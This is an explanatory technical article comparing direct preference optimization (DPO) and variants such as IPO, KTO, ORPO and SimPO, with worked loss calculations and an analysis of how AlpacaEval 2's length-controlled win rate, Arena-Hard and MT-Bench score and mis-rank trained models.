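# Head-to-head comparisons of DPO variants and whether their reported gains reproduce

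## DPO, its main variants and three ways to compare them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer that a rater chose and another that the rater rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to imitate the raters and then train the language model to earn high rewards. DPO replaces both steps with a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, which takes a few lines of code. Since 2023 researchers have published dozens of variants of this loss, and most of the papers report that the new loss beats DPO. Fewer studies have trained the losses side by side under shared conditions, and those studies often find smaller gains or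 none.

DPO comes late in a model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers teaches it to respond to instructions, and preference training starts from the fine-tuned model. One recipe that recurs in the literature on variants takes Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, runs SFT on UltraChat, some 200,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then trains on UltraFeedback, about 63,000 preference pairs labelled by a strong language model rather than by people. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) both use this model and these datasets, *SimPO* in one of its four set-ups.

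Before preference training, the developer freezes a copy of the SFT model to serve as the reference model. DPO uses it to measure how far the trained model has moved from the reference on any given answer. If no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

### The DPO loss, term by term

For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing), the loss is

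$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \times \text{gap}), \qquad \text{gap} = \bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\bigr] - \bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

and training averages it over all pairs.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. An answer is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is negative and falls with every token. Each pair of square brackets contains one answer's log-ratio, which is the trained model's log-probability for that answer minus the reference model's. The log-ratio is positive if the trained model gives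 the answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The gap is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's.

The gap is multiplied by β, and the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the result into a predicted probability that a rater would prefer the chosen answer, under the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The minus log makes the loss small when this probability is close to 1. At the first training step the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

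Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$. The weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an older objective that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight. On requests for summaries, the model trained with that objective repeated the word "when" over and over.

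β decides how soon the weight fades. It starts at half its maximum and falls to a tenth once β times the gap reaches about 2.2. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, that takes a gap of 22; at β = 2 it takes 1.1. A large β therefore keeps the model close to the reference model, while a small one lets it travel far, sometimes too far.

DPO is a pairwise loss, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the gap widens and the chosen answer's log-probability can still drift down.

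### How the variants multiplied

According to Lambert, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when DPO appeared in May 2023. People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until about that autumn. Two open chat models trained with DPO, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, followed, and then researchers proposed a series of new loss functions.

In October 2023, Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO (identity preference optimization) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) followed in February 2024 and *ORPO* (odds ratio preference optimization) in March. Three more variants appeared that year: CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which Xu and colleagues developed for machine translation, R-DPO, and SimPO (simple preference optimization). In July, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues added LN-DPO,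 a length-normalized DPO, in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. The pace has slowed little, if at all, since then. *AlphaPO* (2025) changes the shape of SimPO's reward, and *SLIME* (2026) proposes another objective.

DPO has so many variants partly because a new loss is easy to write, and many differ from DPO by one line of code. Lambert, who calls the variants a "zoo", thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. This is a practitioner's judgement from a lecture, not a measurement, but his list of recent releases is consistent with it. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO in 2025, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined it with a classification loss, and Liquid AI's LFM2 used the length-normalized form. The list includes none of the other variants named above.

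### What each variant changes

In the formulas below, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the trained model's log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of those probabilities to the reference model's, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the answers' lengths in tokens. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l)$.

| Variant | Loss for one pair | Change from DPO, and the reason |
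|---|---|---|
| IPO | $\left(r_w - r_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Pulls the gap toward a fixed target, so that training cannot widen it without limit and overfit. |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\left(1-\sigma(\beta r_w - z)\right) + \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta r_l - z)$ | Scores each answer separately as desirable or undesirable, so that developers can use data that do not come in pairs. |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta \ell_w - \beta \ell_l) - \lambda \ell_w$ | Drops the reference model to save memory and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer. |
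| ORPO | $-\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$, with $p = e^{\ell/n}$ | Merges SFT and preference training into one stage, with an odds ratio that suppresses rejected answers more mildly than a probability ratio. |
| R-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l + \alpha n_w - \alpha n_l)$ | Adds a length term, so that pairs with a longer chosen answer push the model less toward long answers. |
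| LN-DPO | $-\log\sigma\left(\beta \frac{r_w}{n_w} - \beta \frac{r_l}{n_l}\right)$ | Divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, for shorter answers and less sensitivity to hyperparameters. |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\left(\beta \frac{\ell_w}{n_w} - \beta \frac{\ell_l}{n_l} - \gamma\right)$ | Drops the reference model and scores answers by average log-probability, to match how the model generates text, and demands a margin γ. |

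In the KTO row, $z$ is β times the average KL divergence between the trained and reference models, which measures how much their output distributions differ. The two weights can compensate for imbalanced data, such as a dataset with many bad answers and few good ones. KTO is a pointwise loss, meaning it adjusts each answer's score separately.

IPO addresses a problem that arises because most preference datasets hold one label per pair, so a preference that four raters in five would share looks unanimous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous preference implies an infinite score difference, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues consider a case with two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, where raters always prefer the first. DPO ends with a probability of 1 on the first answer for any β, while IPO ends at $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.62 for β = 1 and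 0.99 for β = 0.1, so β still affects the result. They support this with simulations of three and four possible answers, but they trained no language models, and they acknowledge that stopping training early also reduces the problem. How much the problem hurts a model that sees each pair only once or a few times is an empirical question.

The main argument for SimPO, which drops the reference model, is that DPO rewards improvement relative to that model, while a trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. They also point to the memory that a second model takes up. This argument is weaker than it seems because the reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities can be computed once in advance. Lambert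 recommends doing this, which cuts peak memory by about half.

*AlphaPO* credits ORPO with introducing length normalization, though Meng and colleagues list it as part of RRHF, a ranking loss from 2023. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with length-normalized DPO because the model could otherwise have ranked 447 of the pairs correctly by length alone.

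Greek letters don't have consistent meanings across DPO variants. λ multiplies the preference term in ORPO but the SFT term in CPO, so raising it gives preference training more weight in ORPO and less in CPO. Some ORPO code calls λ "beta", although ORPO has no equivalent of DPO's β.

### One pair through three losses

Suppose the chosen answer in a pair has 200 tokens and the rejected answer has 100. The trained model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −180, and the reference model gives it −190. For the rejected answer, the trained model gives −100 and the reference model gives −104. Training has made both answers more likely, but it has raised the log-probability of the chosen one by more.

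For DPO, the log-ratios are 10 and 4, so the gap is 6. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid's input is 0.6, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6)$, about 0.44.

With the same gap of 6 and β = 0.1, IPO's target is $1/(2 \times 0.1) = 5$, so its loss is $(6-5)^2 = 1$.

SimPO ignores the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, which is −0.9 for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one, a difference of 0.1. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the input to the sigmoid is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, and the loss is about 0.85.

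The losses have different scales, so comparing how each would change the model is more useful than comparing the sizes of these three numbers. At the same β and on the same pair, DPO would widen the gap further, with its weight at about 70 per cent of the starting value, while IPO would narrow it because 6 is already past the target. SimPO would widen its own difference, which at β = 2 must reach 0.25 per token to clear the margin.

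Now change β and leave everything else alone:

| Loss on the same pair | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.44 | 0.049 | 0.000006 |
| IPO | 1 | 25 | 33 |
| LN-DPO | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| SimPO (γ = 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

At β = 2, a normal setting for SimPO, DPO learns almost nothing from this pair. At β = 0.1, a normal setting for DPO, SimPO would need a log-probability difference of 5 per token to clear its margin, which is unrealistic when the answers average about −1 per token. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Although this β is at least twenty times DPO's default, the two aren't directly comparable, because SimPO's β multiplies an average over tokens and DPO's multiplies a sum. On this pair, the scaled differences are fairly close, at 0.2 and 0.6.

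LN-DPO's loss barely changes in the table for the same reason. Its log-ratios per token are 0.05 and 0.04, and a difference of 0.01 leaves the loss close to its starting value of 0.69 at any of these settings. LN-DPO would need β = 60 for the sigmoid's input to reach 0.6, as it does with DPO here.

Because answers differ in length, a loss also cannot simply drop the reference model and keep DPO's summed log-probabilities. The sums for this pair are −180 and −100, so the longer answer looks far worse although it is better per token. At β = 0.1, CPO's preference term would be about 8 on this pair. DPO cancels nearly all of the difference between the sums by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, −190 and −104. SimPO removes it by averaging over tokens, and *AlphaPO* describes γ as a constant that stands in for the reference term.

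Papers also scale the IPO loss differently. Meng and colleagues and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) print it as in the table above. Azar and colleagues, who write τ where the table has β, multiply the square by τ, which turns the loss of 1 into 0.1. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) moves β inside the square, which gives $(0.6 - 0.5)^2 = 0.01$ for the same pair. All three versions have their minimum at a gap of 5, but their gradients differ by up to a factor of 100. Optimizers such as Adam cancel most of a constant factor like this, but it still matters if training caps gradient size at a fixed limit or adds an SFT term to the loss.

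### Three kinds of comparison

If the same β means different things in different losses, training every loss with the same settings is not necessarily a fair comparison, but it is still legitimate as long as the reader knows what it tests.

A **fixed-setting comparison** trains every loss with the same preset hyperparameters. It shows which loss does best for a developer who copies those settings unchanged. The preset can favor one loss over another, as with the pair above, where a β of 0.1 suits DPO but severely hurts SimPO, and a β of 2 does roughly the opposite. The ranking can also depend on other shared conditions, such as the starting model. Saeidi and colleagues trained DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from one SFT model on one dataset, and KTO came out ahead on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored by GPT-4. When they skipped SFT and started from the base model, DPO and IPO did poorly on that benchmark,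 while KTO and CPO did about as well as before.

A **peak comparison** tunes every loss and compares their best configurations to see how good each loss can get. Ahrabian and colleagues use "peak" in this sense, for the "best possible scenario". A peak is only as trustworthy as the search behind it, since a narrow grid can miss a loss's good settings altogether. Results also vary by chance between training seeds, so the best score from many runs is partly due to luck.

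The third kind asks what a developer should **expect for a given tuning budget**, the number of configurations that he or she can afford to try. Suppose that a study has run $N$ configurations of a loss and sorted their scores from lowest to highest, $s_1$ to $s_N$. A developer who tries $n$ of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best can expect a score of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\left[\left(\tfrac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

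With $n = 1$ this is the average over configurations, and as $n$ grows it approaches the peak. Two invented losses show how much the budget can matter. Loss A scores 10, 10, 10 and 22 in its four configurations, and loss B scores 16, 17, 18 and 19.

| Configurations tried | Loss A, expected best | Loss B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
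| No limit (peak) | 22.0 | 19.0 |

Loss A has the higher peak, and a developer who can afford no more than four tries should still pick loss B.

The DPO paper compares methods in more than one way. For steering the sentiment of film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO with four values of β. They trained PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, with four limits on its distance from the reference model, and then compared the whole curves of reward against distance. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a single β of 0.5, which they "did not meaningfully tune", so the result may understate DPO's performance.

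A comparison can be misleading when a paper tries some losses more times than others. Someone who tried loss A five times and loss B once would, on average, report A ahead by more than 1.5 points, even though A would trail by 4.5 points with one try each.

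## How AlpacaEval 2 scores a model and corrects for length

Comparing losses requires a score for each trained model, and for chat models that score is usually based on another language model's judgments. Most papers on DPO variants use the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Each has a fixed list of prompts and a rule for converting the judgments into a score.

### The three benchmarks

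AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, many of them simple requests, such as which language people speak in Argentina or how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. The model under test and a baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every prompt. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

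Li, Chiang and colleagues introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They started from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt showed, such as specificity or a need for domain knowledge. They discarded every prompt that scored below six and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result leans toward technical problems. For each prompt, the judge first writes its own solution, then rates the two models' answers on a five-point scale, and does so again with the order swapped.

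MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories and no baseline. The judge scores each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80 |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | None |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | Probability of preferring the model | Five-point preference, twice per prompt | Mark from 1 to 10 |
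| Score | Raw and LC win rate | Win rate | Average mark |

MT-Bench is too coarse for comparing variants. Li and colleagues took 20 strong models and counted, for each benchmark, the pairs whose 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4 per cent of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2's LC win rate 83.2 per cent, and MT-Bench only 22.6 per cent. Meng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored every method they tried between 7.9 and 8.3. The original model scored 8.1 and its DPO-trained version 8.0, even though DPO had raised the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0 to 40.3 per cent.

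The case for using a language model as judge rests on its agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other, in a comparison that drew on 58 experts. Agreement is lower for AlpacaEval 2, though on different data. In *RainbowPO*, a study that combines components of several variants, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) cite 68.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 67.5 per cent for Llama-3-70B. Two judges that agree with people about equally often can still score the same model very differently. When Zhao and colleagues scored one DPO-trained model with both, its LC win rate was 41.9 under GPT-4 Turbo and 57.8 under Llama-3-70B.

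All three benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, *FairJudge*, a paper on training better judges, still listed MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena among the standard frameworks, although a citation is weak evidence that people still use them to rank new losses. The judges behind the published tables are GPT-4 models from 2023, and scores from a newer judge are not comparable with those tables. On MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 8.1 with GPT-4 as the judge and 6.9 with GPT-4 Turbo. That 1.2-point drop is three times the full spread between methods under GPT-4.

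### Why longer answers win

LLM judges prefer longer answers. People do too, so the first AlpacaEval did not correct for length. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model builders could exploit the judge's preference much further than they could with human raters.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the win rates of several models changed when the models were told to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the baseline, won 22.9 per cent of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to be detailed. Changing one sentence in its instructions moved its win rate by 41 points, while most papers on DPO variants report gains of a few points.

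### The regression behind the LC win rate

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They cannot observe this, so they estimate it with a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a probability from a weighted sum. For prompt $x$ the prediction is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\, d_x\right)$$

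where $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid as in the DPO loss. θ stands for the model's general quality relative to the baseline. $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences over all prompts. The function tanh flattens out at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer gains almost nothing from further length. The weight φ measures how strongly length sways the judge for this model. $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ is the model's sensitivity to it. (Dubois and colleagues write $\gamma_x$ for $d_x$, which has nothing to do with SimPO's margin γ.)

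A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard (more than 120) first estimates the difficulty of each prompt. With those difficulties fixed, a separate regression for each model then estimates θ, φ and ψ from that model's 805 verdicts. Because each model has its own regression, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change older scores.

To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average what remains:

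$$\text{LC win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x}\sigma(\theta + \psi\, d_x)$$

Setting the length term to zero is the same as setting $\Delta_x = 0$, which is the case of equal lengths.

Take an invented model with θ = −1 and φ = 0.6, and a prompt of average difficulty, so that $d_x = 0$.

| Length of the model's answer | Length term | Predicted win probability | Contribution to the LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
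| One standard deviation shorter | −0.46 | 19% | 27% |
| Equal to the baseline's | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.46 | 37% | 27% |
| Three standard deviations longer | 0.60 | 40% | 27% |

The correction therefore lowers the score of a model that writes more than the baseline and raises the score of one that writes less. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters. Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 1,388, went from a raw win rate of 29.0 to an LC win rate of 40.4, and GPT-4's June 2023 version rose 20 places. The open models trained on preferences fell the most. A Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9 to 30.0, and another trained with KTO fell from 33.2 to 29.7. Both wrote answers of more than 2,500 characters.

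Like an ordinary win rate, the length-controlled (LC) win rate lies between 0 and 100, is exactly 50 when the baseline is compared with itself, and changes from 30 to 70 when the model and baseline are swapped. An alternative proposal, dividing the win rate by a function of length, loses most of these useful properties.

### The evidence that the correction helps

Dubois and colleagues compared the new metric with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and equals 1 when they match exactly, rose from 0.94 with raw win rates to 0.98 with LC win rates. A bootstrap test gave p = 0.07 for this improvement and p = 0.06 for the improvement over MT-Bench. The paper calls the increase in correlation significant, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

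The correlation is also lower among strong models. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 for the LC win rate, 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.90 for MT-Bench. When they also controlled for style in the human votes, the LC win rate fell to 0.88, just below MT-Bench. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard using prompts from the site that supplied those votes, so their comparison may slightly favor it. The drop from 0.98 is still expected, because models are easier to rank when some are far better than others.

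For DPO variants, the main weakness of both checks is that they compare finished chat models from many developers. A study of DPO variants compares several models trained from one starting point on one dataset, often with scores a few points apart. A high correlation across a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that the LC win rate ranks those models correctly.

The test for verbosity gives a mixed picture too.

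| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | LC win rate, concise to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the correction reduced the relative spread from 25 to 10 per cent. Measured in points, it worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral but did little for the others. Claude 2.1 still moves by 12 points, down from 15, and GPT-3.5 Turbo moves slightly more than before. The relative spread fell partly because the win rates rose. Some of the remaining movement may be justified, since a very short answer can leave out something the user needed.

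### What the correction leaves in

The regression detects an effect of length by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, and it can only remove an effect it detects. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by nearly the same margin on every prompt, the length term is always near its maximum, and the regression cannot distinguish it from θ. Dubois and colleagues also penalize large values of φ, so the fit would attribute most of the advantage to the model's quality.

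Dubois and colleagues added this penalty because someone could otherwise raise a model's LC win rate by cutting its answers down to a few characters except where the model does well at about the baseline's length. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7, and the LC win rate was 25.9 without the penalty and 12.2 with it, still more than three times the raw rate.

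Longer answers can also contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does. In its controlled experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass. If so, correcting for length removes the reward for padding and some of the reward for telling the user more, and the score does not show how much of each was removed.

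The length correction leaves other judge biases in the score. Dubois and colleagues mention that the judge favors lists and its own outputs, but they don't correct for either. Li and colleagues extended the regression approach to Arena-Hard, controlling for the density of headers, bold text and lists as well as answer length. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 44.5 there without special instructions and 53.5 when told to give more detail. With style control, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the plain one, 39.8 against 41.7. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without this control.

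Finally, the validation dates from a time when few people had tuned models against the LC win rate. Dubois and colleagues note that a feature can predict human preferences well until developers start optimizing for it. Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that reached an LC win rate of 72.4, against 55.0 for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. In September 2024 the Gemma model ranked 25th overall on Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, and first among models of its size.

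### How the correction reorders the variants

The choice between raw and LC win rate can decide which loss looks better. Meng and colleagues trained nine methods from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf chat model. Five of them appear here in order of answer length on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
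| R-DPO | 1,784 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16.1 |
| DPO | 1,808 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |

CPO beats DPO by 3.9 points on raw win rate and ranks second of the nine, but on LC win rate it loses to DPO by 3.0 points and ranks eighth. Its answers are 48 per cent longer than SimPO's and 79 per cent longer than DPO's. On Arena-Hard, CPO beats SimPO, though their confidence intervals overlap (20.8 to 25.0 for CPO, 18.8 to 22.7 for SimPO). Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favor long answers because its score has no length penalty. But long answers are not enough for a high score there, since IPO wrote the second-longest answers on that benchmark and scored only 16.2.

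In Zhao and colleagues' runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO leads KTO by 1.7 points on the raw win rate but trails it by 3.7 on the length-controlled (LC) win rate. Meng and colleagues found the same reversal between these two methods on that model.

The SimPO paper argues that SimPO hardly exploits length because its length-controlled (LC) win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. That pattern holds in three of the paper's four main set-ups. In the fourth, shown here, SimPO writes more than the baseline and loses 2.7 points to the correction, though it still leads DPO by 5.3 points.

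The direction of the length correction can also help catch mistakes. For CPO trained from the base version of Llama 3, the SimPO paper's main results table gives a raw win rate of 8.1 and an LC win rate of 10.8, while an appendix table gives 13.7 and 12.3. CPO's answers averaged 2,495 characters in the appendix table, longer than the baseline's, so the raw win rate should be the higher of the two. The appendix is therefore probably right, and the main table seems to mix up the rows for CPO, RRHF and another ranking loss, SLiC-HF.

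### One public model, two scores

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a fixed model that anyone can download, so two papers that score it should get about the same result. Meng and colleagues report an LC win rate of 26.0, while Zhao and colleagues report 22.92.

Neither paper explains the gap, but it may come from the settings used to generate answers. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Top-p limits each pick to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches that value, so at 0.1 the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Meng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 for their Llama 3 models. They had tried five temperatures with DPO in one set-up and kept the best for every method, so they evidently expected the setting to matter. But it is unclear which settings produced the published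 26.0, because they list the untouched model's average length as 1,899 characters in one table and 1,920 in another, which suggests that they scored two sets of answers.

The judge could also explain the difference in scores. Meng and colleagues report using the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, while Zhao and colleagues don't specify which version of GPT-4 Turbo they used. The prompt template is a less likely cause, since Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval's default and Meng and colleagues say they followed the benchmark's protocol. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they ran the model themselves or copied a published score.

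The two papers' scores for the starting model differ by 3.1 points, which is as large as many of the gains at issue. Zhao and colleagues report that their method raises Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92 to 51.66, a gain of 28.7 points. With the other paper's score for the same model as the baseline, the gain would be 25.7 points. For the same reason, it is risky to compare a variant's score from one paper with DPO's score from another, even when the model, the benchmark and the nominal judge all match.

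### Four sources of noise

If a researcher trained and scored a model, then repeated the whole procedure with new prompts, the score would differ for four reasons. The new prompts would suit the model better or worse. The model would write different answers even to the same prompts, unless it always picked the most likely token, as Meng and colleagues had their models do for Arena-Hard. The judge might reach a different verdict on the same pair of answers. A new training seed would also produce a slightly different model.

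Published tables usually give one figure for uncertainty. Meng and colleagues report a "standard deviation" of 1.3 points for both CPO's and DPO's AlpacaEval 2 results on Mistral. This must be a standard error, the typical chance error of an average, because single verdicts at a win rate of 24.9% have a standard deviation of about 43 points. Yes-or-no verdicts on 805 prompts would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.249 \times 0.751/805}$, or 1.5 points. The reported figure is slightly smaller because the judge gives probabilities.

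The model writes one answer to each prompt, and the judge gives one verdict on it, so this figure mixes three of the four sources together. If $V$ stands for the variance that each source contributes, the chance error in a reported score is roughly

$$\text{error}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{prompts}} + V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{judge}}}{805} + V_{\text{seed}}$$

The published standard error estimates the fraction but omits the last term, the effect of the training seed. The seed changes the model that writes all 805 answers, so adding prompts does not average its effect away. Measuring it requires training the model again with a different seed, but the SimPO tables show only one score per method and set-up.

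$V_{\text{judge}}$ covers only random variation in the verdicts. If the judge consistently prefers a certain style, that preference affects the verdicts on every prompt without increasing the standard error. The 16-point difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B as judges of one DPO model is systematic in this way.

Standard errors for the LC win rate need care. Zhao and colleagues report a σ of 0.77 for a model's LC win rate and 1.46 for its raw win rate, without defining either σ. Correcting for length should not halve the uncertainty. The smaller figure probably measures the spread of the regression's predictions, which vary less from prompt to prompt than the verdicts do. It would then leave out much of the noise in the verdicts.

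Arena-Hard's intervals may be too narrow for a different reason. Li and colleagues compute them by resampling each model's 1,000 judgments, but these come in pairs on the same two answers. If the two verdicts in a pair always agreed, there would be only 500 independent judgments, and the true interval would be about 1.4 times as wide.

The standard error of each score is only a rough guide when comparing two losses. If both standard errors are 1.3 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap must exceed about 3.6 points to be significant at the 95 per cent level. CPO's raw lead of 3.9 over DPO barely passes. The real threshold is probably lower, because both models answer the same prompts and a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Calculating it requires the verdict on each prompt. Even then, the result holds only for the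 two trained models, since a second training run with either loss could produce a different score.

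## SimPO's claim to beat DPO and seven other methods

In the NeurIPS 2024 version of the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues claim that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches". They compare it with DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO, CPO and the ranking losses RRHF and SLiC-HF. They tuned every method and compared each at the best settings they found, and they describe the tuning in enough detail for readers to judge its fairness.

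### Why SimPO normalizes length and adds a margin

DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so a long answer produces a larger update than a short one and can dominate training. SimPO divides by length to prevent this. Meng and colleagues tested the effect by measuring the Spearman correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's value. Without the division, the model also kept scoring the chosen answer below the rejected one when the chosen answer was shorter.

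Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is a poor predictor of how long a model's answers are. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four set-ups, by up to 26 per cent.

The margin γ comes from work on classifiers, where requiring the correct class to win by a fixed amount often improves results on new data. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its LC win rate rose and then fell. A larger margin also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers, and a margin that is too large degrades the model's text.

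DPO has a margin too, although nobody sets it. In the notation of the first section, its loss is the same as

$$-\log\sigma(\beta \ell_w - \beta \ell_l - \gamma_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\bigl[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

For the pair worked through there, the reference model's log-probabilities were −190 and −104, so DPO's margin at β = 0.1 is −8.6. DPO's margin varies from pair to pair and can be negative, whereas SimPO applies the same positive margin to every pair in the dataset.

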